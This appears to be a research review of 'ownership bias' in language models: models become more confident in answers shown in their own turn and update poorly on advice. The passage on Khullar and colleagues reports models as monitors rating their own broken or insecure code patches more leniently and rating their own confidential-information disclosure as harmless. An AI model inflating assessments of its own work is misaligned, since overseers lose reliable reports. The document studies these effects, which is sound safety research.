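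This benchmark is the model's earlier confidence, not its accuracy, but the two can be connected for Gemma 3 12B. The model never changed a visible answer after neutral advice, so its final answers were as accurate as its first ones. Its first-turn confidence had an ECE of 0.09, so its average confidence and accuracy differed by at most 0.09. Even if the model was underconfident by that much at first, a rise of 0.21 would leave it about 0.12 too confident.

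The results for the other models were similar:

| Model | Drop in changes of answer when shown (points) | Score, neutral advice, hidden | Score, neutral advice, shown | Score, opposing advice, hidden | Score, opposing advice, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 0.001 | 0.210 | -0.300 | 0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | -0.079 | 0.144 | -0.338 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | -0.154 | 0.136 | -0.312 | -0.250 |
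| o1-preview | 24.5 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-4o and o1-preview received a harder version of the task, with the two latitudes closer together, because GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right. After neutral advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones. OpenAI doesn't provide o1-preview's logits, so we only know how often it changed its answer, which was 42.6% of the time when the answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. The fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreeing advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). It evidently couldn't use the advice, and the researchers did not analyze the model further.

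The size of the rise varies widely with the kind of advice. The ideal observer gives the same figure whether or not the answer is visible, so the shown score minus the hidden score gives the effect of visibility for each kind. For Gemma 3 12B, this effect is 0.21 with neutral advice, 0.39 with opposing advice, and 0.04 with agreeing advice, where confidence was already close to its maximum. For GPT-4o, it is 0.29 with neutral advice but only 0.06 with opposing advice, so seeing its answer did little to keep that model confident when the advice disagreed.

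### Three controls

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model copies the letter from its earlier turn without reconsidering the question. To test this, the researchers used a task that the model could do almost perfectly, picking the even number from a pair. In one condition, they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its own correct answer in 8.8%, so it was still processing the question.

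This rules out blind copying, but a visible letter could still add a fixed bonus to its own log-odds that the even-number task is too easy to detect. A bonus of 3, for example, would raise the probability of the model's answer to a latitude question from 0.75 to 0.98. On the even-number task, the model might give the wrong letter log-odds of -7, and the same bonus would raise that letter's probability to only about 0.02. The model would then correct nearly all the planted errors and still be far too confident about latitudes.

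A second possible explanation is that the model relies more on text in its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. In the original experiment, its earlier answer was in the prompt, but it had to recall the latitude of a city such as Ban Pa Sak. To test this explanation, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so the evidence was in the context too. Accuracy was 76.0%, close to that on real cities. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible, so most of the effect remained. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the effect shrank. Its main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, but a figure caption describes the effect as significantly lower. Either way, the difference between context and weights can't be the main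 cause. However, the model still had to find the right entry in a list of 400 cities, while its earlier answer was a single letter near the end of the prompt.

The third control has most influenced how people interpret the study. The researchers told the model that the answer came from another language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency, which Stocker and Simoncelli proposed for people, and not from anchoring on any visible answer.

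This result also counts against simple repetition, because if the letter alone produced the effect, changing its supposed author should have made no difference. The model's behaviour is also the reverse of what the evidence justifies, since another model's answer is new information and its own is not. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which gave the model a reason to ignore the answer, and invited it to change somebody else's answer instead of its own. The preprint reports only changes of answer for this control, not whether the rise in confidence vanished too.

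A later experiment, in Xinyi Ni's *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), found no such difference between answers presented as the model's own and answers presented as someone else's. Ni used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and academic multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The model first answered with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then replayed this text either as the model's own previous turn or as "another participant's worked solution", and added a note saying that the answer was a different, wrong option. Replaying a correct answer reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points when it appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it appeared as someone else's. When a persuasive false argument accompanied the note, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't exclude a difference of about five points between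 the two presentations.

The two experiments don't contradict each other outright, because Ni replayed reasoning, which a model can check regardless of who wrote it, whereas the latitude experiment showed only a letter, which is only as reliable as its source. Ni's closest condition to the relabelling control quoted the bare answer as another participant's, but about a fifth of the outputs hit the length limit, and Ni drew no conclusion from them. The evidence here that the bias depends on authorship comes from one prompt and one model. Experiments that keep the text fixed and change only its speaker are a better test.

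### Over-reaction to opposing advice

When the model's own answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.75 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 3:1 to 9:7, which is a probability of 0.56. A drop 2.58 times as large would take the probability to 0.27, and the model would switch answers. The average ratio of actual to correct change was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Agreeing advice had close to the correct effect, with ratios between 1.08 and 1.26.

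The confidence levels at which the model switches show the same error without relying on a ratio. An ideal observer gives up an answer only when its confidence in that answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so it would switch below 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. In the hidden condition, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not when its first confidence was below 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96 respectively. It therefore often gave up answers it held with 70% confidence on the advice of an adviser with 50% accuracy, even though the prompt described 50% as random chance.

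The ideal observer assumes that the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, although the prompt describes both as trained on the same data. Shared errors would justify moving further than the ideal observer does towards an adviser more accurate than the model, but less far towards a less accurate one. Gemma over-reacted to weak advisers too, so shared errors can't justify its over-reaction.

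The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to defer to others (sycophancy). That doesn't fully explain their results, because a model that simply deferred should also give too much weight to agreement, and these models didn't. A narrower explanation fits better: models have learned that a challenge usually means they made a mistake. This is often true in ordinary conversations, because people tend to question answers that look wrong. The experiment doesn't test whether models learned this from training.

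Stubbornness and over-reaction can coexist because they are responses to different inputs. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which first confidence, the advice and the visibility of the answer each add a term to the log-odds of the final confidence. For Gemma 3 12B answering trivia questions with four options, a visible answer added about 1.4, enough to raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.80. Opposing advice subtracted up to about 3, depending on its stated accuracy. The same statistical model also closely fitted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice maths problems, so the two effects are not limited to geography.

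When an adviser opposes a visible answer, the two effects work in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 27B they cancelled almost exactly, for a score of 0.007. Testing only that condition would have made the model appear to update almost perfectly on average, even though it was making two large errors. GPT-4o reacted much more strongly to advice, giving up 83.8% of its visible answers and 87.9% of its hidden ones. A user could therefore see the same model become more confident after a neutral follow-up but abandon its answer when someone disagrees.

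### Is the hidden condition a fair baseline?

The comparison uses the hidden condition as a neutral baseline. This is reasonable for Gemma 3 12B, whose confidence changed by only 0.001 from the first turn when its answer was hidden. But when the answer was hidden, confidence fell by 0.079 for Gemma 3 27B and by 0.154 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence was 0.29 higher with the answer shown than with it hidden, and slightly more than half of that gap comes from the fall in the hidden condition. Only 0.136 is a rise above the first turn. For Gemma 3 27B, the fall accounts for about a third of the gap.

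The right measure of the bias depends on what caused the loss. The hidden prompt may itself create doubt, because it tells the model that "xx" has replaced its answer and then invites it to change that answer, which could suggest that something was wrong with it. In that case, the gap exaggerates the effect of seeing the answer, and the rise since the first turn is the better measure.

But the loss could also be a version of the artefact that Chen and Risen found in studies of choice. Small differences in wording shift a model's probabilities, and the model is more likely to choose an option when its probability happens to be high. When a second prompt measures the same option again, its probability tends to fall back. This would also happen in the shown condition, but the larger rise would mask it. The full gap would then be the right measure. The design cannot separate these explanations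 because it has no condition where the second prompt contains neither the earlier answer nor a sign that an answer was deleted. The effect of visibility without advice is therefore between 0.14 and 0.29 for GPT-4o, between 0.14 and 0.22 for Gemma 3 27B, and close to 0.21 for Gemma 3 12B.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) includes something close to the missing condition. In its experiment, a model completed statements of fact, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted "agents" then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. In one condition its first answer stayed visible, and in another it was replaced by the words "(answer submitted)". In a third, the model gave no first answer and responded only after seeing the agents' answers. The experiment used only facts that the model had got right on its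 own. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Own answer visible | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Qwen3.5-4B gave in 27 points more often with the placeholder than when it had never answered. The moderator's wording also differed slightly between these two conditions, so the placeholder may not account for the whole difference. Even compared with the lower of these two baselines, a visible answer reduced the rate from 62% to 8%. For Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, the two baselines are close together, and both are well above the rate with the answer visible.

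Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, gave in more often when it could see its own answer. It is the oldest of the four models and the only one that received the exchange as a chat, with the other agents' statements in the user's turn. The other three models continued a plain transcript. Either difference might explain the reversal. Ni and Zou also treat the comparison between visible and hidden answers as exploratory because they had not preregistered a prediction about it.

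### Belief or repetition?

A higher probability for the letter "b" counts as higher confidence only if that probability reflects how likely b is to be correct. There are two reasons to doubt that it does once the letter is already in the text.

The researchers fitted the correction to Gemma 3 12B's confidence (a temperature of 3.3) to first-turn answers only and applied it unchanged to the second turn. If an answer's corrected confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.96, its uncorrected probability rises from 0.974 to 0.99997, and a model that samples from the uncorrected probabilities would then change the answer about once in 36,000 attempts. This is why Gemma never changed a visible answer after neutral advice. Fitting a new temperature to the condition where the model sees its answer would remove most of the apparent overconfidence, because it would lower average confidence until it matched the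 model's accuracy of about 75%. The result is therefore best understood as showing that a correction that works before the model sees its answer stops working afterwards. That matters to anyone who calibrates a model on single questions and then relies on its probabilities in a longer conversation.

The other reason is that models tend to continue a text consistently, even when there is nothing to believe. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers told models to choose secretly among ten numbered options. Nothing in the transcript recorded a choice, so none existed. When the researchers picked an option by sampling and wrote it into the conversation, the models preferred it in about 99% of continuations. No option was correct, so the 99% reflects the recorded "choice" rather than confidence in a fact, and following that record was the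 right thing to do. Models may likewise treat a request for a "final answer" about a latitude partly as a request to restate the answer already in the conversation.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that accepts images, to reason about and answer each of 200 visual maths problems several times, with all its earlier attempts in view. After one round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1, but its accuracy did not improve. The paper interprets this as the model becoming more committed to repeating itself. The experiment never hid the earlier answer, so it can't show how much of the change came from the answer and how much from the reasoning.

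A visible answer also seems to do more than make its own wording likelier. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested 22 open models on yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport. It placed "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn and then asked a different question about the same subject. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for some questions and less likely for others, whereas simple repetition would have made it more likely every time. These results do not show that models become surer of the original answer.

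One way to separate the two would be to swap the letters of the options before asking again. If the model's confidence follows the latitude to its new letter, repetition of the letter cannot be the cause. Another way would be to ask the model, after it answers, for the probability that each latitude is correct, which does not require it to write the letter again. The latitude experiment did neither, and its best evidence against repetition is a relabelling control for which confidence was not reported.

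### Results on newer models

Huang and Zhang ran the broadest test on recent commercial models, covering eleven from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In their main task, the model read 240 short moral stories and said whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The first answer stayed visible, and they calculated how often a second answer would differ if the model ignored the first. For example, if a model calls an action wrong in 5 of 21 attempts, then after giving that rare answer it should switch back 76% of the time if it answers afresh. Seeing a bare verdict cut switching away from rare answers to 0.53 of the expected rate, and seeing a verdict with reasons cut it to between 0.37 and 0.40. The question between the two answers contained no pushback, so this corresponds roughly to neutral advice.

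This extends the latitude study's first result, that models changed their answers less often, to commercial models from 2026. The tendency was not uniform, as Claude Haiku 4.5 switched away from its rarer answers much more than from its usual ones. It also did not hold when a user confidently stated the opposite view. Nine of the ten models in the main comparison then mostly or often returned from a rare answer to their usual one. A model seems most likely to keep a visible answer when nobody objects and it would probably have given that answer anyway.

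The effect of ownership may also be weaker in newer models. In Wang and Koch's *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), most models followed a moral view more closely when the prompt presented it as the model's own memory than as a suggestion. The regression coefficient was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.14 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 for Qwen-3.7-Max. The older Phi-4 showed no effect, so age does not fully explain the differences.

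Ni's experiment measured both the benefit of keeping a right answer and the harm of keeping a wrong one. When Qwen3.5-27B could not see its earlier work, it corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers after receiving a one-line note with the correct answer. When it could see its own reasoning and answer, it corrected only 23.3% after the same note. Even without a note, the model corrected itself less often when it could see its work (8.5% of the time instead of 21.4%). After allowing for this, the note's effect still fell by about 40 points. Giving the correct reasoning along with the correct answer raised the correction rate to 71.4%, so the model could still respond to an argument.

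These newer experiments all measured what models answered. None compared how confident a model was when its answer was shown and when it was hidden, so the evidence for a rise in confidence under this design still comes from Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o.

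## Experiments that change who appears to have written the answer

Hiding a model's answer removes both the text and the sign that the model wrote it. An experimenter can separate the two by leaving the answer visible and changing only its apparent author. If confidence shifts, the words of the answer can't be the cause, because they are the same in both conditions. A chat can indicate who wrote the text by whose turn it appears in or by a statement such as "you wrote this", and these two methods have had very different effects.

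### The same answer in either turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, six open models in all, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They presented each of a question's four options as the answer, one at a time, in two kinds of prompt. In one, the user asks the question, the assistant's turn gives the option as the answer, and the user then asks about confidence. In the other, a single user message contains the question, the answer and the request for confidence. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage and their scale of seven phrases. They also ran the test on GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI.

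All 18 combinations of open model and measure gave higher confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The table shows the average gaps, and the calibration error of the open models in each condition.

| Measure | Confidence gap, six open models | Confidence gap, GPT-5.2 | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.076 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
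| Seven phrases | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The size of this ownership bias depends heavily on how confidence is measured, so a single figure is a poor measure of how biased a model is. Qwen3 30B had the smallest gap of the six open models on P(True), at 0.070, and the largest on the phrase scale, at 0.461. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.110 on P(True) but only 0.015 when it gave a percentage.

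Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Some wrong options that received almost no confidence in the user's turn received up to 60% in the assistant's turn. Total confidence across a question's four options was already above 100% in the user's turn, and it rose to an average of roughly 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the measure. The bias also appeared on maths word problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, with average gaps from 0.075 to 0.196.

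Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident it is, which is free and requires no retraining. As the table shows, this change lowered the average ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 on the three measures. On the phrase scale, the chat models became better calibrated than the base models they came from (0.240 against 0.340), but they remained worse on the other two measures.

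Moving the answer to the user's turn makes the models' confidence less inflated, but the remaining error is large. One option in four is correct, so assigning 25% to every option, regardless of the question, would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answer in the user's turn, the models' average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases did better than this baseline, and only slightly.

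The benefit may also differ in ordinary use. Because the researchers inserted every option, most of the answers were not the model's own choices, and three quarters were wrong. Lowering confidence nearly always helps on such a set. But the models' own choices on these questions were right between 58% and 83% of the time. For a model that is right 80% of the time, an 18-point reduction would bring a stated confidence of 95% down to 77%, which is close to correct, but would bring 80% down to 62%, which is much too low. Moving the answers also improved calibration on the open-ended tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call those answers self-generated but don't describe how they obtained them.

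Inserting answers the model never chose has the advantage of ruling out a real preference for the chosen option as the explanation, because the gap appears for all four options. Such preferences undermined the early experiments on people. The result also resembles those of the experiments that misled people about their choices, since in both cases a false record of having given an answer was enough to raise confidence in it.

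The other weakness is that the prompts differed in wording as well as in which turn contained the answer. The assistant version began with an instruction to answer the question and ended by asking about "your answer". The user version introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and asked about "the answer". The word "your" might raise confidence, or the instruction to answer might lead the model to treat what follows as a considered reply. The experiment shows that the assistant version raises confidence, but not which of these differences is responsible.

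### Why agreement with the user cannot explain the gap

Sycophancy, the tendency to defer to the user, should make a model more confident in answers that come from the user. All seven models were less confident in such answers, so if sycophancy had any effect here, it reduced the measured gap.

The models may still have been sycophantic, because the user in this experiment never endorses the answer. A "question (with answer)" reads like an entry in a question bank. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested cases where the user does take a side. Models judged disputes between the user and another person, and the researchers swapped which position the user called their own. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both shifted substantially towards the user's position. Qwen2.5-7B did so in all 60 disputes, although GPT-4.1 leaned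 against the user in a minority of them.

A model can therefore have both biases, and the wording of the user's message may determine which has more effect. A direct test would compare an answer in the assistant's turn with the same answer in a user message that begins "I think". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Models rating their own code and actions

Khullar and colleagues studied a more practical case, in which a model checks its own work before someone relies on it. Ten models wrote patches for bugs in real software projects and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. In the fresh-context format, the patch appeared in the user's message with no sign of who had written it. In the same-turn format, the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. In the later-turn format, the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for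 a rating.

The researchers checked the ratings against software tests that showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 in the later-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working and one broken patch, GPT-5 would rate the broken one higher about 1% of the time in a fresh context and about 11% of the time in the same turn. Most of the inflation was in the ratings of broken patches. Working patches may have had less room to rise, but the inflation is still harmful because a reviewer's main job is to catch broken patches.

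The same leniency affected judgements of safety. The researchers got the model to introduce a security weakness in some patches, and in one setting it was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that it was the author. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure of confidential information as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

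Khullar and colleagues tested whether the shift occurs because the fresh-context prompt sounds more critical. They used the same formats to have models rate other models' patches. If the wording made the difference, it should have affected these ratings too, but the shift was much weaker and often disappeared. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The later-turn prompt for correctness also used the phrase "the above patch", not "your patch", so it avoided the pronoun that complicates the MMLU experiment.

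GPT-5 had almost no difficulty recognising its own broken patches in a fresh context, with an AUROC of 0.99. This counts against another possible explanation for the difference between a model's own patches and those of others, which is that a model may find its own mistakes hardest to judge, and uncertain ratings are easier to shift.

Implied authorship also changed the ratings on 200 prepared scenarios of computer use, such as handling suspicious emails, even though none of the rating models had produced the actions. When prepared essays on ethical questions appeared to be their own, three of the ten models rated them as less harmful on average, and seven rated them as more harmful. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

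Reusing one set of examples to test every model as a monitor is convenient, but those examples are off-policy, meaning that the model being tested didn't write them. In the patch experiment, such a test would have given a nearly perfect score to a format that performed clearly worse when the model judged its own work.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of its own code patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases, longer reasoning went with a weaker effect. They suggest the effect was weaker because the later prompt leaves out the reasoning behind the patch, which makes the patch look less like something the model would produce from the text it can see.

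### Can models tell inserted text from their own?

If leniency depends on whether a model really wrote the text, something in the network must respond differently to the model's own text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report which text is theirs. They began with questions about harmless preferences, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all the earlier text attributed to it.

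Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preference, and never flagged text it had written itself. It did worst when the insertion was a complete earlier turn, the format closest to that of the experiments on confidence and code. Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

These figures are low partly because the models had to answer immediately. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, or received a description of how such insertions work, its balanced accuracy on complete earlier turns rose to between 69% and 72%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text it flagged and the share of genuine text it accepted, so guessing gives 50%.) But models rarely bring up possible tampering without being asked, and in a separate test with altered conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

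A model may also act on a difference that it doesn't report. After text was inserted as its earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still identifying the text as its own. Detecting an insertion and returning to the usual preference seem to depend on different features of the text. When another model rephrased the insertion, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 to 22.7 in three Claude models, but the rephrasing had little effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. That depended mainly on whether the insertion contradicted the preference.

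Some of models' apparent skill at recognizing their own work comes from superficial clues. One test program had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text wasn't its own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding session as theirs if it had succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model goes easy on a patch because it has concluded that it wrote it, since Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency towards patches that failed. The two experiments used different models and kinds of coding task, but together they suggest that a model's claims about authorship are a poor guide to what influences its ratings.

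There is a less direct way to look for recognition. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and higher when many tokens share it. They gave Llama 3.1 70B responses that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was lower when it read its own responses, whether these stood in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any chat. Putting a response in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base version of the model, before chat training, barely showed either effect.

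So the turn in which the text appears and its true origin both matter, and a model can respond to each without mentioning authorship. However, low entropy doesn't mean the model is confident that an answer is right. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigned high probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that such words tend to lower the entropy of what follows, even in a base model. A model that appears to recognize its own work may therefore be responding partly to the text's predictability.

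The results also suggest that ownership bias does not require a model to recognize its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found essentially no difference between own and foreign text in models with about two billion parameters, and the difference grew with size. Yet Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the MMLU experiment, had the largest ownership bias of the six on P(True), at 0.312. Gemma 3 27B had gaps between 0.158 and 0.321 on the three measures, but it almost never noticed an insertion in the preference tests. A lettered answer also offers few stylistic clues about who wrote it. The simplest account is that these models treat whatever is in the assistant's turn as their own.

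### Does it matter what the prompt says about the author?

The evidence seems contradictory on whether explicitly telling a model who wrote an answer affects how it treats that answer. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that a visible answer came from another model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to change its mind. Khullar and colleagues had models rate insecure patches in a fresh context, telling them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point across these conditions on a ten-point scale, whereas implied authorship had a large effect.

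A third experiment, with a better design for this question, found a clear but modest effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models wrote nothing, so they couldn't recognise their own selections by writing style. The same models then scored selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and each label was true half the time.

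Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. Compared with ratings without any label, six judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as someone else's. For research proposals, the effect on the overall score was smaller, 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale. The "own" label raised ratings of novelty but slightly lowered ratings of feasibility.

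Naming a model as the author affects its scores less than saying "you" wrote the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov gave three current models documents that he had written himself, with filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". On a scale from 0 to 10, using the judge's own family name instead of a rival's changed the average score by -0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol, -0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and +0.05 for Gemini 4 Argon. The effects on individual documents were larger and varied. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, they ranged from -0.56 on one document to +0.75 on another, so a filename can affect a score without making the model favour its own family overall.

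The table sets out what the main experiments changed.

| Experiment | What changed | What the model judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | The turn, along with "your answer" or "the answer" | Answer options, most of which it would not have chosen | Confidence 0.16 to 0.27 higher in the assistant's turn |
| Khullar and colleagues, implied author | Fresh context or assistant's turn | Code patches by itself and by other models | Its own broken patches rated higher; much weaker effect on others' patches |
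| Khullar and colleagues, stated author | "You", another model or no author, in a fresh context | Insecure code patches | Averages typically within 0.5 of 10 points |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Whether the prompt credits another model | One-letter answers about latitude | Visible answer no longer reduces changes of mind |
| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" or "another language model" | Selections of story ingredients | 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale for "your own" |

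The studies disagree less once their ratings are on a common scale. Half a point out of ten is 5% of the range, the 0.43 points that Chae and colleagues found are about 7% of theirs, and the effect on research proposals is about 2%. A statement about authorship usually moves ratings by a few percent of the scale. Khullar and colleagues describe their differences as small because they compare them with the effect of implied authorship, while Chae and colleagues test whether the effect differs from zero, so both can be right.

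In the latitude experiment, a statement seemed to remove the whole effect. The experiment counted how often the model changed its answer, and a small change in confidence can greatly change that count. Suppose Gemma's corrected confidence in its first answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45. The correction divides the log-odds by 3.3, so the uncorrected probability, which the model samples from, falls from 0.66 to 0.34. The model would then change its answer 32 percentage points more often, though its corrected confidence fell by only 0.10. Without confidence figures for the relabelled condition, we can't tell whether the statement removed a large rise in confidence or a small one that happened to cross the threshold for many questions.

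Kumaran and colleagues also told the model that it had not written an answer the conversation showed as its own, whereas Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written something when nothing else in the context indicated this. A model has reason to trust the structure of a chat over a user's unsupported claim about what the model wrote. Claiming and denying authorship need not have equal and opposite effects. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, telling GPT-5.5 that a selection was its own had almost no effect, but telling it that another model had made the selection lowered the score by 0.34.

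The kind of material probably matters too. A patch, like the written reasoning in Ni's experiment, contains evidence that a model can check regardless of who wrote it, while an answer given only as a letter does not. Story ingredients have no correct rating, which leaves more room for an authorship label to influence the model's rating. If so, stated authorship should matter most when the content gives the model little basis for judgment. None of the experiments tested this directly, since each used one kind of material or changed the task and the scale together.

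### An experiment that would decide

Three explanations remain for the effects of apparent authorship. Models may be more confident in anything that appears in the assistant's turn (role), or they may respond to phrases such as "your answer" (wording) or to features of text they really produced (recognition). No experiment described here varies all three independently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed role and wording together, and did not separately test the answers a model would really have given. Khullar and colleagues varied the role and the answer's true author, but tested statements of authorship only in a fresh context. Chae and colleagues varied the wording and the true author, but not the role.

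A complete design would use short worked answers, half from the model under test and half from another model, with the same share correct in each half. Each answer would appear in the assistant's turn in some prompts and in the user's turn in others. For each position, one prompt would attribute the answer to the model under test, one to another model and one to no one. Combining the two sources, two positions and three attributions gives twelve conditions. All of them would end with the same question, such as "What is the probability that 16.8 is correct?", which avoids the word "your" and doesn't invite the model to change the answer.

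If role is the cause, confidence should be higher in the assistant's turn for both models' answers, even when the prompt attributes them to another model. If wording is the cause, confidence should depend on the stated author and not on the turn. If recognition is the cause, moving an answer into the assistant's turn should raise confidence only when the model wrote it. Mixed results are likely. In the patch experiment, the assistant's turn had most effect on a model's own code, which suggests that role and recognition work together. The MMLU experiment suggests that role or wording is enough to raise confidence when the answer is too short to recognise.

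A smaller version would repeat the MMLU experiment with "the answer" in both prompts to measure how much of the ownership bias remains without the pronoun. If most of it remains, developers need to move the answer to another turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise. Otherwise, changing one word in the follow-up question could work nearly as well. If the results were reported separately for the option each model would have chosen, they would also show whether the correction helps with the answers users receive.

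## Measurements inside the network

Ownership bias must arise in the computation that turns the text a model reads into the confidence it states. Researchers can record and alter this computation in an open model. Dharshan Kumaran, who also led the latitude experiment, has done much of this work.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and Gemma 3 27B has 62. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens, but never later ones, to each token's list. The network turns the final layer's activations at the last token into probabilities for the next token.

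A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. If the probe predicts accurately on new questions, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether it does. Researchers average the activations over a set of high-confidence trials $H$ and subtract the average over a set of low-confidence trials $L$, which gives a direction $v$. While the model processes a new question, they add a multiple of $v$ to the activations $r$ at one token and layer:

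$$v = \mu(H) - \mu(L), \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

Steering leaves the input text unchanged, so if the model then states higher confidence, the added direction caused the change. A probe can't show this, because the information it reads may only correlate with the cause. However, steering shows only that the network responds to a direction, and the activations may never vary that much along it in normal use.

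### How a stated confidence forms

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when a model computes the confidence it states. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and got 77.4% right. A new prompt then showed the model each question and its answer, described as "an answer you previously provided". After the answer came a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its level.

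The model might assess the answer only at that colon, once the prompt has asked for a rating. Or it might already assess the answer at the line break, before the request, and only retrieve the result at the colon. The experiments favour the early assessment, which follows this path:

1. At the line break, attention gathers information from the answer's tokens, mainly in layers 22 to 28.
2. By about layer 25, the activations at the line break contain an assessment of the answer.
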